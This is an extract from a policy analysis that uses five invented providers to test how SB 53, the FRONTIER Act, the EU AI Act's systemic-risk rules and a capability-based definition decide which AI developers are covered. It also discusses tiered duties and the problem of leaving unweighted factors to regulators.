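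The capability test in the table uses the wording of Senator Warner's July bill. In the last column, a regulator must take all three considerations into account but has no instructions on how to weigh them. "Probably" and "uncertain" mark results that the text leaves open.

| Invented provider | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic-risk duties | Capability test | All three considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
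| Big laboratory | All duties | Heaviest tier | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Funded start-up | Light duties | Light duties | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Open-weight firm | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain: only if designated | Covered | Uncertain |
| University group | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Fine-tuning firm | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

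All the definitions cover the big laboratory, even if it has good safeguards, but they disagree about the other cases. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject arguments based on safeguards. They treat safeguards as a way to manage the risk, which the developer must do anyway.

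The American laws and the EU treat the funded start-up differently because only the American laws take its revenue into account. Under SB 53, the start-up must publish a report with each new model, but the report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), reserves both civil penalties and the duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk for large developers. California could therefore cover the start-up without learning whether its model is dangerous.

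The FRONTIER Act would let the government fine a frontier developer of any size. The Act's report has a section on catastrophic risk, but that section covers assessments made under a safety framework, which the start-up does not need to have. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the sponsors' original June draft defined frontier developers as having more than $50 million in revenue, so the start-up would have had no duties.

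The open-weight firm used 4% of the compute that would bring it under the American laws. California's legislators knew they were leaving such firms out. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

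The European Commission could designate the open-weight firm's model only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It is unclear whether a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would qualify. If the Commission did designate it, the firm would also lose any open-source exemption it had.

The university group falls outside SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it used too little compute, and probably also because of the kind of model it built. Both apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. A model that works only with DNA would probably fail that test, so the group would probably remain uncovered even if it had used a thousand times as much compute or the threshold were lowered.

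EU law has a similar limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines exclude narrow models, such as one trained on weather patterns with 10^24 operations. The same reasoning should exclude a DNA model, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Warner's wording has no such limit, but it covers a model that "could be modified" to perform dangerous tasks, and nobody knows whether this one could be.

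SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the fine-tuning firm's own training counts. The FRONTIER Act omits that phrase, which leaves more room to count the original developer's compute as the firm's own. Adding the phrase to the FRONTIER Act would remove much of the doubt.

In the EU, the fine-tuning firm would become the provider of the modified model only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which here is 5 × 10^25 operations. If the firm did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit under the guidelines would instead be a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That limit is 15 times lower, but a day's work by ten people would still use far less compute than either.

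Warner's bill would burden this firm the most. An insurance model built on a model that is good at hacking could presumably be adapted for hacking, so it fits the bill's definition. The bill does not define "provider", and the firm sells the model. Read literally, the bill would require the firm to give the National Security Agency 21 days' access before launching a claims assistant, even though anyone could already download the more dangerous original model.

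### One year later

Suppose a year passes and none of the laws change. The open-weight firm doubles its training compute to 8 × 10^24 operations, and another company releases an open model that is better at hacking than any of the firm's.

| Definition | Open-weight firm after a year | What it would take to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Still not covered | A new statute |
| FRONTIER Act | Still not covered | A new statute, because officials can only raise the threshold |
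| EU systemic-risk duties | Depends on how the firm trained the model | Nothing, or a decision to designate the model |
| Capability test | Still covered | A new statute, or a finding that the model is not dangerous |
| All three considered | Still uncertain | The next yearly rule |

Only under the EU's rules can the firm go from uncovered to covered without any government action. If it uses its 8 × 10^24 operations to train a new model from scratch, it stays at 80% of the European threshold. But the European Commission treats whatever a developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model. If the firm uses those operations to continue training last year's model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the model has systemic risk.

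The two methods could produce equally capable models. It still makes sense to count all the compute, because otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by training in small instalments. But this rule gives a firm near the threshold a reason to throw away a good model and start again, which wastes computing power without improving safety.

The Commission could also designate the new model, but the firm's case against designation may get stronger even as its model improves. Under the guidelines, "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability. If the leading closed models improve faster, the firm's model will be further behind them than it was a year earlier, even though it can do more damage. This moving standard suits a law about frontier models better than a law about hacking, where the danger depends on how well the targets are defended.

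Under Warner's wording, the firm stays covered even after a better open model comes out, because coverage depends only on what a model can do. Under a test of marginal risk, the regulator might stop covering the firm without changing the rule. Both positions are defensible, but the marginal test should apply to each kind of danger separately, because a new model that is better at hacking may be worse at biology.

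The better open model could also affect how the FRONTIER Act applies to the big laboratory, perhaps unintentionally. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines catastrophic risk partly as help with a weapon, where that help "is not publicly available". Once a strong open model offers the same help, the laboratory could argue that its own model's help is already publicly available. But another clause excludes information that people can get from sources "other than a foundation model", which implies that help from rival models should not count as publicly available. SB 53 has the second clause but avoids the conflict, because it refers to "expert-level assistance" whether or not the public can get it elsewhere.

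The fine-tuning firm's position may also change, even though its own work has not. If it switches to the new open model and that model took 6 × 10^26 operations to train, its allowance in the EU rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. But under the capability test, the firm becomes more likely to be covered because it is starting from a more dangerous model.

### All of them, any of them, or tiers

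A regulator could turn the three considerations into yes-or-no conditions. Suppose the conditions are that the developer has more than $500 million a year in revenue or research spending, that its model has a dangerous capability, and that the developer has published the model's weights.

If a provider must meet all three conditions, the rule covers none of the five. The big laboratory and the start-up have not published their weights, and the open-weight firm is too small. If any one condition is enough, the rule covers the big laboratory, the start-up, the open-weight firm, the university group and every student who posts a small model online, and probably the fine-tuning firm.

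Publication causes most of the difficulty because, by itself, it is a very weak indicator of danger. If the definition used only the other two conditions, requiring both would cover the big laboratory and the start-up, while requiring either would add the open-weight firm and perhaps the fine-tuning firm. Publication is more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do before release than for deciding who is covered.

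The choice between "all" and "any" also changes which mistakes the regulator makes. Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of dangerous providers and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and these errors are independent. If the rule covers only providers that meet all three tests, it misses about 27% of the dangerous providers and wrongly covers 0.1% of the harmless ones. If meeting any one test is enough, it misses 0.1% of the dangerous providers but wrongly covers about 27% of the harmless ones. Since there are far more harmless providers than dangerous ones, the second rule could create thousands of unnecessary compliance files.

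Existing laws differ on whether all tests must be met or just one. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to meet both its revenue test and its spending test. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk on the basis of either high-impact capabilities or a Commission decision. Allowing a Commission decision to be enough makes sense because an official has to look at the model first, which keeps harmless models out.

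Tiers avoid much of the conflict because different conditions can trigger different duties. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argue that moving a threshold is often a poor way to spare one group, and recommend adding tiers, exemptions and separate definitions for separate duties. Workable tiers for the five providers might look like this.

| Duty | Who has it | Which of the five |
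|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 operations | Big laboratory, start-up, open-weight firm, university group |
| Remove the safeguards and test again before publishing the weights | Developers that plan to publish a model that did well on the first test | Open-weight firm, and perhaps the university group |
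| Write a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue or research spending | Big laboratory, start-up |

The fine-tuning firm has no duties as long as the rule counts only its own compute. The open-weight firm avoids the yearly audit but still has to find out how dangerous its model is, which is the information the government needs most. SB 53 takes the opposite approach by letting small developers leave risk assessments out of their reports.

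Testing would be hardest on the university group. The Future Society estimates that testing a model of roughly this size costs about €464,000, which could use up a large part of a research grant. A cheaper first step would be to ask what the training data contained. If the group had left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, a short test might be enough. If the group had included those viruses, the government could run and pay for the full test.

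Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting a developer from some duties if its model has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. That would suit the start-up, which can watch what its users do, but not the open-weight firm, which can't.

They also suggest a general exemption for open models, which the regulator could narrow only with strong evidence that open models materially add to a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not work, and that the new restriction goes no further than necessary. The regulator might meet this standard for the open-weight firm in the first year. After the better open model appeared, it would struggle to show that the firm's model added to the risk. That is fair to the firm, but the regulator should then be examining the better model.

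### Why a list of factors is not enough

If a law requires a regulator to consider three things but doesn't set their weights, officials can reach opposite results from the same facts. Suppose two officials review the open-weight firm and score each consideration out of ten. Both give the model's hacking ability 7 points in favour of coverage and the burden on a 150-person firm 6 points against.

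The two officials disagree about how to count the publication of the model's weights. The first adds 3 points in favour of coverage because nobody can take back published weights, so the total is 7 − 6 + 3 = 4 and the firm is covered. The second subtracts 3 points because researchers and small businesses depend on open models, so the total is 7 − 6 − 3 = −2 and the firm is not covered.

The two officials could still reach different decisions even if both counted publication in favour of coverage. Suppose the second thinks Congress was mainly worried about small firms and so counts the burden twice. The second official's total is then 7 − 12 + 3 = −2, and the firm is still not covered. Real officials seldom add up points, but they make the same judgements in words. Both officials have considered every factor and can give sensible reasons, so a court that reviews only whether the decision was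 reasonable could uphold either decision.

The EU also assigns no weights to its criteria for designating a model, which are listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the Commission must make an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The open-weight firm's compute would count against designation, and the hacking test results would count in favour.

But the European list is easier to use because every item on it helps show whether a model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. Small firms, national security and open weights have no such shared question. The burden on a small firm doesn't show how dangerous its model is, so an official has to decide how to weigh the danger against the paperwork. Congress would be leaving the main policy choice to whoever held that job.

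Congress could narrow the range of results by setting the order in which the regulator applies the considerations. The regulator would first decide whether a provider's model could cause serious harm. It would then use the firm's size to choose how many duties to impose, and the release of the weights to choose which tests to require. Under that rule, both officials would have to cover the open-weight firm and could disagree only about its duties.

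A statement of purpose would also help, but its wording matters. Arnold and Bernardo offer two samples. One would extend a law only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. The other would tell the regulator to exclude models it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. Nobody knows whether the university group's model is dangerous, so the first wording probably leaves it out and the second keeps it in. For an untested model, the second wording is safer if the only duty is testing, but the first is fairer if the duties include a yearly audit.

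The regulator could also publish worked examples, as the Commission did for narrow models such as those that play chess or transcribe speech. Hard cases would be the most useful. An example about a 150-person firm with a strong hacking model would show developers and future officials how the considerations fit together. An example about a company with $20 billion in revenue would add little, because that company would clearly be covered.

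Guidance of this kind is easy to postpone. The Commission can specify and update its designation criteria by delegated act, under a provision quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Its research centre has already published studies on benchmarks and on the reach of models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Yet the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and put the systemic-risk criteria aside, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A new threshold would help with ordinary cases, but the open-weight firm would still not know whether to expect designation.
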